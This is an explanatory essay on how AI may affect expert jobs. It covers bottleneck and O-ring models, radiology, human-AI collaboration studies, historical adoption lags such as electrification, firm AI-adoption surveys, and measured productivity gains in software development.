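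If AI speeds up nine tenths of the work by a factor s, output rises by a factor of 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/s). This factor never exceeds 10, however large s is, because 40 conversations would fill her week even if the drafting took no time. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that the part of a program that has to run in sequence limits the benefit of adding processors.

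The formula assumes that every lease needs its full hour of conversation. A clearer draft with a good written summary might need less. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. The gain in output is then

(0.1 + 0.9 × s^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1)).

When σ is zero, the lawyer needs both parts in fixed proportion, and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, the formula approaches the Cobb-Douglas case, which economists often use for moderate substitution, and the gain approaches s^0.9.

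| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Gain when AI is 10 times faster | Highest possible gain | Share of her time on the human tenth when AI is 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 5.3 times | 10 times | 53% |
| 0.5 | 6.8 times | 100 times | 26% |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 7.9 times | no limit | 10% |
| 2 | 9.1 times | no limit | 1% |

If she charges by the hour, the last column is also the conversation's share of the price of a lease. With fixed proportions (σ = 0), that share grows from a tenth to more than half, and it approaches the whole price as AI gets faster, because extra drafts are useless without extra conversations. In the Cobb-Douglas case (σ = 1), the share stays at a tenth, though output is much larger. When σ is above 1, the share falls towards zero. Better AI therefore raises the relative value of the human part only if σ is below 1.

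*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that σ is below 1 for the economy's tasks. It also lets people move from tasks that AI takes over to tasks it can't yet do, which eases the bottleneck and raises output. But the lawyer then faces more competition for the hour of work that has become valuable. And if clients want no more leases than before, 19 lawyers can now do the work of 100.

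### Weak links

Amdahl's law is about time, but a job can also depend on the quality of its weakest part. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer built a theory of production on this idea and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his model, the quality of the whole job is the product of the qualities of its tasks. If a deal involves five tasks and the lawyer does each at a quality of 0.8 out of 1, the quality of the whole is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

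Now suppose AI takes over four of the tasks and does each at 0.95. The product of those four scores rises from 0.41 to 0.81, so any improvement in her remaining task adds about twice as much to the whole deal as before. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) add in *O-Ring Automation* that her time is fixed, so with four tasks gone, she can spend all of it on the fifth and do it better. If that raises her quality from 0.8 to 0.9, the whole deal reaches 0.73.

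Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise when AI automates part of a job. They also argue that widely used indices, which add up how many of a job's tasks are exposed to AI, overstate job losses when the tasks depend on one another. Firms may also adopt AI in jumps rather than gradually, because the benefit of automating one task depends on which others they have automated.

The same multiplication favors replacing the lawyer once AI can do the fifth task better than she can. If AI also does that task at 0.95, the whole deal reaches 0.77 without her, and keeping her lowers it to 0.73. Her pay could fall before then. Gans notes that the effect on wages becomes hard to predict once full automation is a credible threat, because she may be contributing more than ever while also becoming easier to replace.

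In some jobs, handing the nine tenths to AI would make the expert worse at the remaining tenth. The Atlantic's *Three Ways to Think About AI and Jobs* explains a distinction that the economist Luis Garicano and his co-authors draw between strong and weak bundles of tasks. A trial lawyer has a strong bundle. She could let AI read the case law and draft her opening argument, but then she wouldn't know the case well enough to cross-examine a witness or answer the judge. A recruiter has a weak bundle, because he can interview candidates well without having read every rejected CV. The 5.3 in the worked example would be too high for the trial lawyer, since worse work in court would offset some of the time she saved on preparation.

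### Which tasks disappear

The value of the remaining tenth also depends on how many people can do it. Autor and Thompson (2025) illustrate this in *Expertise* with two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over. Accounting clerks stopped recording transactions and reconciling bank statements, and spent more time on problems that needed training. Inventory clerks lost the checking and pricing, which had been the skilled part of their job, and kept the counting, stocking and weighing.

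Between 1980 and 2018, the number of US bookkeeping and accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17, adjusted for inflation. The number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Autor and Thompson argue that this happened because fewer people were qualified for the accounting job once its easy tasks were gone, whereas almost anyone could do what was left of the inventory job.

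Two occupations prove little because much else changed in those four decades, but Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They rated the expertise in each task by the vocabulary of its official description, assuming that specialised work is described in rare words that belong to a recognisable field. Occupations that lost their less expert tasks tended to gain in pay and shrink in numbers relative to others, and those that lost their expert tasks did the reverse. To get closer to cause and effect, they also predicted each occupation's change from the routine tasks it already had in 1977, and the prediction held up well.

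In their model, therefore, an expert can lose out even if the job survives. When automation removes an occupation's last expert task, anybody can enter, and pay falls to the level of unskilled work. Employment rises at first, then slowly shrinks. A lawyer gains if AI drafts the lease and she spends her remaining hour on legal judgement. But if AI supplies the judgement too, leaving her to reassure the client and collect signatures, she competes with people who never went to law school.

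The clerks lost tasks that programmers could write down as rules. Language models aren't limited to such tasks, so what happened to the clerks doesn't show whether lawyers will lose the expert or the routine part of their work. The economic model also assumes that every occupation contains some simple tasks that nobody ever automates, and that people buy a lot more of what an occupation produces when it gets cheaper.

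### Whether cheaper expertise creates more work

A common reply to Shumer concerns the second of those assumptions. *Something Big Is Happening, And Something Big Is Missing* (2026), a post on a personal blog, accepts his account of what AI can do but argues that he wrongly treats the amount of legal or financial work as fixed. It cites the Jevons paradox, named after the Victorian economist who observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. It says that roughly 80 per cent of Americans need legal help but can't afford it.

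In the lease example, lawyers' hours per lease fall by 81 per cent. Suppose the price falls by the same percentage. If each 1 per cent price cut raises sales by 0.5 per cent, clients buy 2.3 times as many leases and firms need only 44 lawyers for every 100 they had before. If it raises sales by 1 per cent, firms still need all 100. If it raises them by 1.5 per cent, firms need about 229.

The post gives no source for its 80 per cent figure, but we can use it for a rough check. If lawyers now serve only the remaining fifth, serving everybody would give them five times as many clients. If AI made nine tenths of their work ten times faster, keeping every lawyer in work would take 5.3 times as many clients, so even serving everybody would fall just short. Many of the new clients would also have small cases.

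More demand for legal analysis also helps lawyers only if each additional analysis still takes some of a lawyer's time. People who have never been able to afford a lawyer are among the most likely to rely on the software alone. The post concedes that the larger market might not employ as many lawyers as today. Machines displaced 90 per cent of farm workers over a century and computers reorganised office work over about 40 years, so new demand had time to develop. The post also acknowledges that two or three years might not be enough time for that to happen.

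### Radiology

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, are the usual example of experts whom AI failed to replace. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because AI would outperform them within five years. The Atlantic reports that the number of radiologists has since risen by 17 per cent, vacancy rates are near record highs, and average US pay has gone from about $350,000 to $570,000. US consumer prices rose by roughly a third over the same years, so a good part of the pay increase is beyond inflation.

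By early 2026 US regulators had authorised about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, about three quarters of them for radiology, according to Assodigitale's *L'IA non sostituisce i radiologi, ma ne trasforma profondamente il lavoro* (2026). Mousa writes in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that CheXNet could already detect pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists in 2017. This made so little difference partly because radiologists spend only 36 per cent of their time interpreting images, according to her figures as summarised in Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*. The rest goes largely on talking to patients, teaching and administration. By Amdahl's law, software that read every scan instantly and perfectly would raise a radiologist's output by a factor of at most 1 / 0.64, or about 1.6, so demand for scans would only have to grow by that much to keep every radiologist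 employed.

For this reason the case is weak evidence about jobs in which AI can do nine tenths of the work. The software also performed worse in practice than in tests. Mousa reports that models can lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy when a different hospital uses them. This is hard to reconcile with a remark by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who knows of no specific task at which radiologists beat AI and suspects that a job is more than a bundle of tasks. Adapting to another hospital's machines and patients is a task that radiologists do and the software did badly, though he may be right that a job also includes something important beyond its tasks.

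West (2025), in *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, argues that the law is much of the reason AI hasn't replaced radiologists. He looked at ten AI radiology products and found none that patients could legally use by themselves. Only one had a billing code, and hospitals could charge for it only in combination with human work. Malpractice insurers don't cover a hospital that lets AI read scans alone. A commenter on West's post replied that regulators may forbid such uses partly because the products don't work well enough yet, in which case the law is not a separate cause.

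West adds that the US restricts the supply of radiologists, so a fall in demand would affect their pay before their numbers, but their pay went up. Radiology is good evidence that accurate AI for one central task can coexist with growing demand for the expert. Demand exceeds supply in Britain too, where Cambrian News' *Staff shortages causing ‘extremely dangerous’ delays to diagnosis and cancer care* reports that eight in ten heads of radiology departments think staff shortages are making patients' conditions worse.

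Some hospital managers believe that only rules now prevent them from replacing many radiologists with AI. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, claims that hospitals could already replace "a great deal of radiologists", and gives screening mammograms as an example. *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, an article on the radiology trade site AuntMinnie, rejects this and argues that patients would bear the risk. Settling the disagreement requires studies of how well AI performs without a radiologist.

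### The expert, the AI and the two together

To find out whether an expert still adds anything, researchers can test an expert, an AI, and an expert using the AI on the same cases. Assodigitale reports a hypothetical example from Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford. An AI finds 95 per cent of the nodules in lung scans and a radiologist finds 90 per cent, but she catches some that the AI misses. If their mistakes are unrelated, she will find nine tenths of the nodules the AI misses, and together they will find 99.5 per cent. She would add nothing if the nodules the AI missed were all too faint for her to see too.

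In practice, a person and an AI working together have mostly done worse than the better of the two alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the pairs did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two, by 0.23 standard deviations. They did worse than the better of the two when making decisions, and had better results when creating something, such as a text. Working together improved the result when the person was better than the AI and worsened it when the AI was better.

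The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before today's language models, but an early trial with one of those models had a similar result. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases and let half of them use GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and the others 74, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors evidently didn't know when to defer to the model, but the cases were written summaries, which suit a language model better than seeing a patient in person.

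How the expert and the AI divide the work matters. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes radiologists working with CheXpert, an AI that reads chest X-rays. When a radiologist disagreed with it, she could only accept its verdict or keep her own, because she couldn't discuss the case with it. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI sorted screening mammograms by risk so that one radiologist, instead of the usual two, could read most of them. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that this found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent less reading. AI substituted for much of the second reader's work and complemented the first reader. The trial had no group whose mammograms only AI had read, so it can't confirm Katz's claim.

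These studies measure single decisions, which are only part of a doctor's job. But if the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found holds, an expert's second opinion helps only while she is at least about as good as the AI. As AI improves, having experts check its work could go from useful to harmful for one kind of decision after another.

### When the bottleneck is automated too

The O-ring argument and Amdahl's law count against replacement only if the expert's last tasks stay human, and those are the most profitable tasks to automate. In the worked example, the client conversation fills more than half of the lawyer's week, so an AI company would earn more by automating it than by speeding up the drafting further. If AI also made nine tenths of the conversation ten times faster, the ceiling on her output would rise from 10 times to 100 times its original level, and she would have to do only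 six minutes of work on each lease without AI.

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which machines get better at a task as they gather data on it. If all the tasks depend on one another, the economy ends up fully automated, provided that more data keeps making machines more productive at every task without limit. This is surprising because such an economy might seem the hardest to automate fully. The condition may not hold for every task, since data about past negotiations, for example, may not help much with a client who has never negotiated before.

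This process could continue even if the remaining experts were highly paid. In the model in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), a job stays human as long as it has at least one core task that AI can't do. As automation nears completion, the number of such jobs and the total income from labour shrink at the same rate, so average pay in the surviving jobs need not collapse. A small number of very well-paid radiologists would fit this model and the O-ring argument equally well.

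Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models what eventually happens to wages. He assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute, and that the supply of compute will keep growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy or advancing science, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which is valuable but need not expand. His examples of supplementary work include hospitality, literature and the work of judges. In his model, AI ends up doing every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it too, and some supplementary work may stay entirely human.

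Wages stay above zero because compute remains scarce and a person who does a task frees some compute for other uses, but they can't exceed the cost of the compute that could do the same work. If $30 of compute can do an hour of the lawyer's work, nobody will pay her more than $30 for it. The same limit applies to supplementary work, because employers would automate that too if people charged more than the compute would cost. Restrepo presents the idea that most human work won't be automated only as an "intriguing possibility", though Fortune (2026) reported it as his argument. In his model, work that escapes automation still doesn't bring rising pay.

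Restrepo nevertheless finds that total wages would be higher than before AI. He argues that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so in a competitive economy workers as a whole can't end up earning less. The argument fails if they also need something scarce that AI can outbid them for, such as land or energy, though Restrepo expects AI to increase the supply of such things. The argument also covers only total wages, so an individual profession's pay can still fall. The drop is sudden if software is the constraint and compute is plentiful, because it comes when AI becomes able to do the last of the profession's tasks, but if compute is the constraint, the change is gradual and workers have time to move to other tasks. Restrepo discloses that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

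Because output keeps growing with compute and wages don't, labour's share of national income tends to zero. By Restrepo's figures, this could take a long time. He estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. If AI needed as much computing as a brain to do a person's work, the world's compute would have to grow by a factor of about 80,000 to 8 million to match its 8 billion people. If AI needed much less, as it already does for arithmetic, compute would reach that point far sooner.

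Which side is right depends on whether AI will remain unable to do some essential part of an expert's job, or will cost more than a person to do it. Autor and Thompson assume every occupation has such a part, and Gans and Goldfarb show what happens while one exists. Restrepo assumes that AI can do everything at some price and that compute becomes abundant. How strongly the tasks depend on one another matters less than it first appears, because strong dependence makes the lawyer's last hour very valuable only as long as AI can't do it. A law could keep that hour for her by requiring a licensed lawyer to approve every lease, as radiology rules now do for scans. Her income would then depend on how many licences the state issued rather than on whether her judgement was better than the software's.

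## Why does the use of AI lag behind what it can do?

An AI that could do the lawyer's whole job would still replace nobody until a firm used it in her place. The third link in the argument is that organisations adopt AI, and the history of earlier technologies is the main reason to doubt that they will do so quickly. The case for slow adoption has four steps. A new method must first be turned into a product that people can use at work. A firm that buys the product then has to fit it into work that it organised around something else. The large gains come only when the firm reorganises that work, which takes money and trial and error. While the old arrangement still functions, the firm has little reason to pay for a new one.

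### The electric motor

The economic historian Paul David made electrification the standard example of this lag. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) compared electrification with the spread of computers (a dynamo is an electric generator). At the time, economists couldn't understand why so much innovation had brought such slow growth in measured productivity.

Factories probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983). At the time, one steam engine or water wheel usually powered the whole building. It turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, and every shaft turned all day, however few machines were running. Early adopters of electricity kept this arrangement and replaced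 the engine with an electric motor. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms.

In the 1890s some factories began to give each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft, which typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs, so even the largest of these savings lowered total costs by less than 1 per cent.

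The bigger gain came from giving each machine its own motor. The owner could then take down the shafts and arrange the machines in the order materials passed through them. The US Government Printing Office fitted in forty more presses without enlarging its building. By 1901 manufacturers estimated that they were getting 20 to 30 per cent more output from the same floor space, machines and workers.

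Most factories took far longer to change. Electric motors supplied under 5 per cent of the capacity for driving machinery in US manufacturing in 1899, 25 per cent in 1909, just over 50 per cent in 1919 and nearly 80 per cent in 1929. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, attribute the delay mainly to old factories that still worked and that owners would have lost money by replacing. Cheap power from regional utilities also arrived only after about 1914. In the 1920s firms built new single-storey factories around the motor. Growth in manufacturing productivity (output relative to both labour and capital) rose from less than 1 per cent a year over the previous three decades or so to more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929.

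Electricity was one cause, and changes in the labour market were another. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and real hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70 per cent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Workers changed jobs less often and employers hired more selectively. David and Wright think these changes and the new factories reinforced each other. The long delay therefore depended partly on American wages, investment and power prices, so another technology could spread faster or slower. David still expected long delays in general. He wrote in *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000) that a technology of this kind needs new equipment, skills, forms of organisation and regulation, among other things, and that putting them in place typically takes "decades, rather than years".

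### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can also make a useful technology look useless for a while. Economists usually calculate productivity growth as whatever growth in output remains after they subtract the contributions of capital and labour:

productivity growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth).

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson point out in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2018) that this calculation leaves out much of what a firm builds when it adopts a new technology, such as trained staff and redesigned procedures.

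Suppose a law firm produces $100 million of legal work a year. For two years its lawyers spend 5 per cent of their time learning to use AI and redesigning how they handle leases, so output falls to $95 million a year. Measured productivity falls by 5 per cent, although the firm has invested about $10 million worth of time in useful skills and procedures. If the new procedures later add $3 million a year, measured productivity ends up 3 per cent above where it started. That overstates the improvement, because part of the $3 million is a return on the earlier investment, which nobody recorded. A graph of measured productivity dips and then rises, roughly in the shape of a J.

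Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the missing investment by comparing firms' stock market values with the assets on their books. If a firm spends a dollar on computers and its value rises by several dollars, they attribute the difference to training, procedures and other assets that accompany the computers. In the later version of their results, they estimate that the level of US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent above the official measure. Most of this gap was related to software and, to a lesser extent, computer hardware. The effects of AI, still years before ChatGPT, were "small but growing".

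The method relies on investors valuing firms correctly, so during a boom it could count investors' optimism as hidden capital. The J-curve is also compatible with almost any disappointing productivity figure, because a technology that will pay off later looks the same at the bottom of the dip as one that never will. To tell them apart, economists need evidence that firms are retraining people and changing how they work.

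### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI in a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They expect the pace at which AI changes the economy to depend on people and institutions as well as on what the models can do.

"AI as Normal Technology" separates inventing methods from building applications, and both from adoption. In Narayanan's slides on the essay, large language models are the method and a code editor with AI in it is an application. In early adoption, individuals make simple apps with the editor, and people and organisations then adapt to what has become possible. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, gives a legal example in which one company trains a better language model, another builds a legal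 research tool on it, and somebody then has to persuade law firms to use the tool. Testing the model provides evidence about only the first of these stages.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each stage has its own speed limit, and that the limits are strictest where mistakes can kill people. Narayanan gives the example of self-driving cars, whose makers can't fully learn how a car copes with rare events on public roads without driving it there. They must go slowly because a mistake could be fatal. A more capable model doesn't remove the need for that experience, though better simulations might reduce it.

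Their later writing keeps the argument but rests it on fewer claims. daily.dev's summary of their September 2025 companion guide, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, emphasises that integrating AI into work takes time even when everyone gets access to the tool at once. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they list building products, changing workflows and dealing with regulation among the speed limits. They also separate this argument from their views on AI safety, which many readers reject even though they accept that AI spreads slowly.

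### What slows a firm down

A law firm that uses AI to review its clients' leases is still liable if the advice is wrong, so a partner has to decide what she is willing to sign. Licensing rules may require her approval in any case. The AI also needs the client's earlier leases and correspondence, which may be confidential or scattered across old systems that don't connect to each other.

Checking the output can use up most of the time saved. If AI drafts in minutes what would take a lawyer five hours, but she needs four hours to verify it, the firm saves about one of the five hours. She can check less as errors get rarer, but the firm has to measure the error rate on its own work. If AI does save time, the firm must also reconsider its hourly billing and how junior lawyers will learn the trade without routine drafts to write.

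A hospital warning system shows why a developer's own test results may not be enough. Epic, a large maker of hospital records software, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In a study published in 2021, Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The tool missed 67 per cent of the patients who developed sepsis, yet it raised an alert for 18 per cent of all patients. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

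This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that safety-critical uses need slow, local testing. But hundreds of hospitals had adopted the tool before Wong and colleagues tested it, so institutions don't always wait for such testing. A hospital that discovers a failure late may become more cautious about the next product, even if that product is better.

### How many firms use AI?

Measured AI use depends heavily on how the survey question is worded. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey used to ask whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". By that definition, use rose from 4.6 per cent of firms at the start of 2024 to 10 per cent in September 2025, according to the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about use "in any business function", which also covers marketing and bookkeeping,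 and the figure rose to 17.3 per cent. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* concludes that the old question largely explains why US adoption had looked so low.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports results up to May from the new question. Two other surveys from about the same period found far more use of AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the annual survey by the consulting firm McKinsey.

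| Survey | What it asked | Who answered | Using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau, 3 May 2026 | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | US businesses of all sizes | 19.8% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, November 2025 to January 2026 | Any current use of AI technology | Nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries | 69% (US: 78%) |
| Tinkoff and colleagues, May to June 2026 | Regular use in at least one business function | 1,719 respondents worldwide | 89% |

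Much of the difference comes from firm size. In the Census figure, a two-person shop and a national bank each count as one business. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 37 per cent used AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18 per cent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, but 32 per cent did when firms were weighted by number of employees. In McKinsey's sample, by contrast, 36 per cent of respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Use also varies by industry, and the Census Bureau found that about 40 per cent of firms in the information sector used AI, compared with 14 per cent in retail.

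None of these figures measures how much of a firm's work AI does. The 69 per cent of firms that use AI today therefore can't be compared with the 50 per cent of factory horsepower that came from electric motors in 1919, which did measure how much of the work electricity did. Yotzov and colleagues asked executives about their own use of AI, which averaged only 1.5 hours a week. If AI doubled what an executive got done in that time, the gain would equal 1.5 extra hours of work, or less than 4 per cent of a 40-hour week.

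Such light use helps explain the best-known result of NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026). More than 90 per cent of the executives reported that AI had had no effect on employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89 per cent reported none on productivity. Yotzov and colleagues defined productivity as the volume of sales per employee, as quoted in NDTV's *Over 90% Of Companies Admit AI Has Done Nothing For Employment*. Executives might easily miss a gain of 1 or 2 per cent in that measure, or attribute it to something else. The three years also include a long period before capable agents existed. The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three years.

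McKinsey's results suggest that large firms are moving beyond trials. Among respondents at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, the share whose employers were scaling up AI agents rose from 27 to 40 per cent in a year, while at smaller organisations it barely changed, at 22 per cent. But the share of respondents who credited AI with any contribution to earnings before interest and tax has so far stayed at 37 per cent, even though 80 per cent said it had made them personally more productive.

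Individuals are gaining before their firms reorganise, roughly as the history of the motor would suggest. Tinkoff and colleagues add that the few organisations with large gains redesign their workflows instead of inserting AI into existing ones. But successful firms may have more money and better managers for a redesign, and McKinsey sells advice on such redesigns.

### Why AI could spread faster than electricity

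Generative AI has reached individuals unusually quickly. Bick, Blandin and Deming estimated in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) that about 39 per cent of US adults under 65 had used it by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out. By their comparison, the internet took two years to reach 20 per cent and the personal computer took three. But they estimated that generative AI assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours, because many people used it only occasionally.

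Revenue is better evidence of heavy use, because business customers often pay based on how much they use. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* cites a fivefold increase in Anthropic's revenue between January and August 2025 as a sign that AI may be spreading faster than earlier technologies. But revenue can come mostly from a few heavy users, such as software companies, so it doesn't show how widely firms have adopted AI. The Foundation calls the evidence on productivity inconclusive.

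The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict speed limits apply to its progress. Some of the delays that held back the motor look less relevant for AI. Firms can use AI over the internet on computers they already own, so they don't need new buildings. An agent that can operate a firm's existing programs as an employee does, by reading the screen and clicking, could also work without new connections between old systems.

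An agent could be worth adopting long before anyone works out the best way to organise a firm around it. Factories that replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else saved very little, because power was such a small part of their costs. Pay, however, is a large part of an office's costs. Suppose that pay is 60 per cent of a law firm's costs and that agents can take over a sixth of the paid work at a tenth of the price. The firm would save 9 per cent of its total costs without redesigning anything, compared with less than 1 per cent for the factory.

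An agent would have to be reliable enough to work unsupervised. GPT-6 Astra scored 41 and 69 per cent on two versions of a business-workflow test, which suggests many tasks would still need supervision. Liability and licensing rules apply to agents as much as to any other software. About a fifth of McKinsey's respondents said the cost of running AI had constrained their use of it.

AI may also shorten the product-making stage that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. In McKinsey's survey, 32 per cent of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build the software itself with coding agents. Such a firm doesn't have to wait for a supplier to notice its problem, but it has to maintain the software and is responsible for it.

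### How to tell whether the lag is shrinking

Rising adoption doesn't prove that the lag is getting shorter, because the models are improving at the same time. The lag is the time between when AI can do a task acceptably and when most firms with that task use AI for it. If it took three years for most firms to use AI for tasks it could first do in 2023, and four years for tasks it could first do in 2026, the lag would have grown, even if the share of firms using AI rose throughout. Measuring the lag requires surveying firms about particular tasks repeatedly over several years.

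US firms have so far adopted AI about as fast as they expected to. At the start of 2025 about 9 per cent planned to use it within six months, and by the end of June actual use matched that figure, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Over 20 per cent expected to use it in the first half of 2026, and the Census figure for early May was 19.8 per cent. If adoption began to run well ahead of plans, that would be a rough sign that the obstacles were easing faster than firms expected.

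Business adoption of AI may have sped up around August 2024. Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, fitted two straight lines to the answers to the old Census question and found that growth rose from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around then. He chose the date that best fitted the data and calls the result exploratory.

Deeper use would be stronger evidence than more users. Executives would use AI for more than 1.5 hours a week, smaller firms would start to catch up on agents, and more firms would see an effect on earnings within a year or so of adopting them. Answers to the Census Bureau's newer questions about training, workflow changes and firms' stated reasons for not using AI could show whether the reorganisation is under way. In medicine and law, insurance terms would be especially informative. If an insurer covered scans read by AI alone without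 charging a higher premium than for scans read by a radiologist, it would be risking its own money on the software being ready.

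## What have output and employment data shown so far?

Programmers took up AI early and use it heavily, so any effect on output should appear first in software. Software development also leaves a record of each stage. Programmers save their changes in small bundles called commits. When a piece of work is ready, they submit a pull request, in which they ask colleagues to check the changes and merge them into the main program. Periodically, the team packages the program as a numbered release for its users. If AI speeds up coding, researchers can measure how much of the gain remains at each stage.

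### One company's attempt to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

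Some of that increase might have happened without AI, because the whole company was under pressure to reach the target. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose AI use hadn't changed. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 per cent. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain came over months of use.

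Developers chose when to start, so the comparison works only if their output would otherwise have moved in line with their colleagues'. It had done so before they started, which is reassuring. But two stricter methods, which compare each developer only with people who hadn't yet started, gave average gains of just 14 and 18 per cent, neither clearly different from zero. He and his colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use, because they treat the company-wide rise of early 2026 as something that would have happened anyway. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

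The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The gain was 44 per cent in code repositories created since 2022, but only 12 per cent in older ones, where it could have been due to chance. This fits Shumer's experience, since his examples were all new apps.

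The extra code created a backlog for human reviewers. The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share reviewed by an AI rose from 19 to 84 per cent. The company relieved the bottleneck largely by automating review. Amdahl's law gives firms a reason to do this, because the steps that are not sped up limit the overall gain.

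Developers didn't have to undo merged changes more often afterwards, so there was no sudden fall in quality. Other damage, such as code that nobody understands well enough to repair, could take longer to appear. He and colleagues regard the company as close to a best case. A count of pull requests also can't show whether its customers got a better product.

### From code to products

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied how three generations of AI tools affected the output of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. Autocomplete suggests code as the programmer types, interactive agents write and edit code alongside the programmer, and autonomous agents complete tasks on their own. Autocomplete raised the number of commits by about 40 per cent. Adding interactive agents brought the gain to 140 per cent, and adding autonomous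 agents brought it to 180 per cent.

| Measure of output | With all three kinds of tool, relative to without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

For these estimates, Demirer and colleagues matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been about as active in the same week a year earlier. They did not use developers from the same year because many who appeared not to use AI might have been using it privately. With this method, any other change between the two years could look like an effect of AI. To check for this, they ran the same comparison on developers who had adopted coding tools without AI, and found very small effects.

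The averages give every developer equal weight, and the gains were larger for people who had been less active. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55 per cent, but their combined output rises by only 11 per cent. The 180 per cent figure is therefore the average user's gain, and it probably overstates the growth in the total amount of code.

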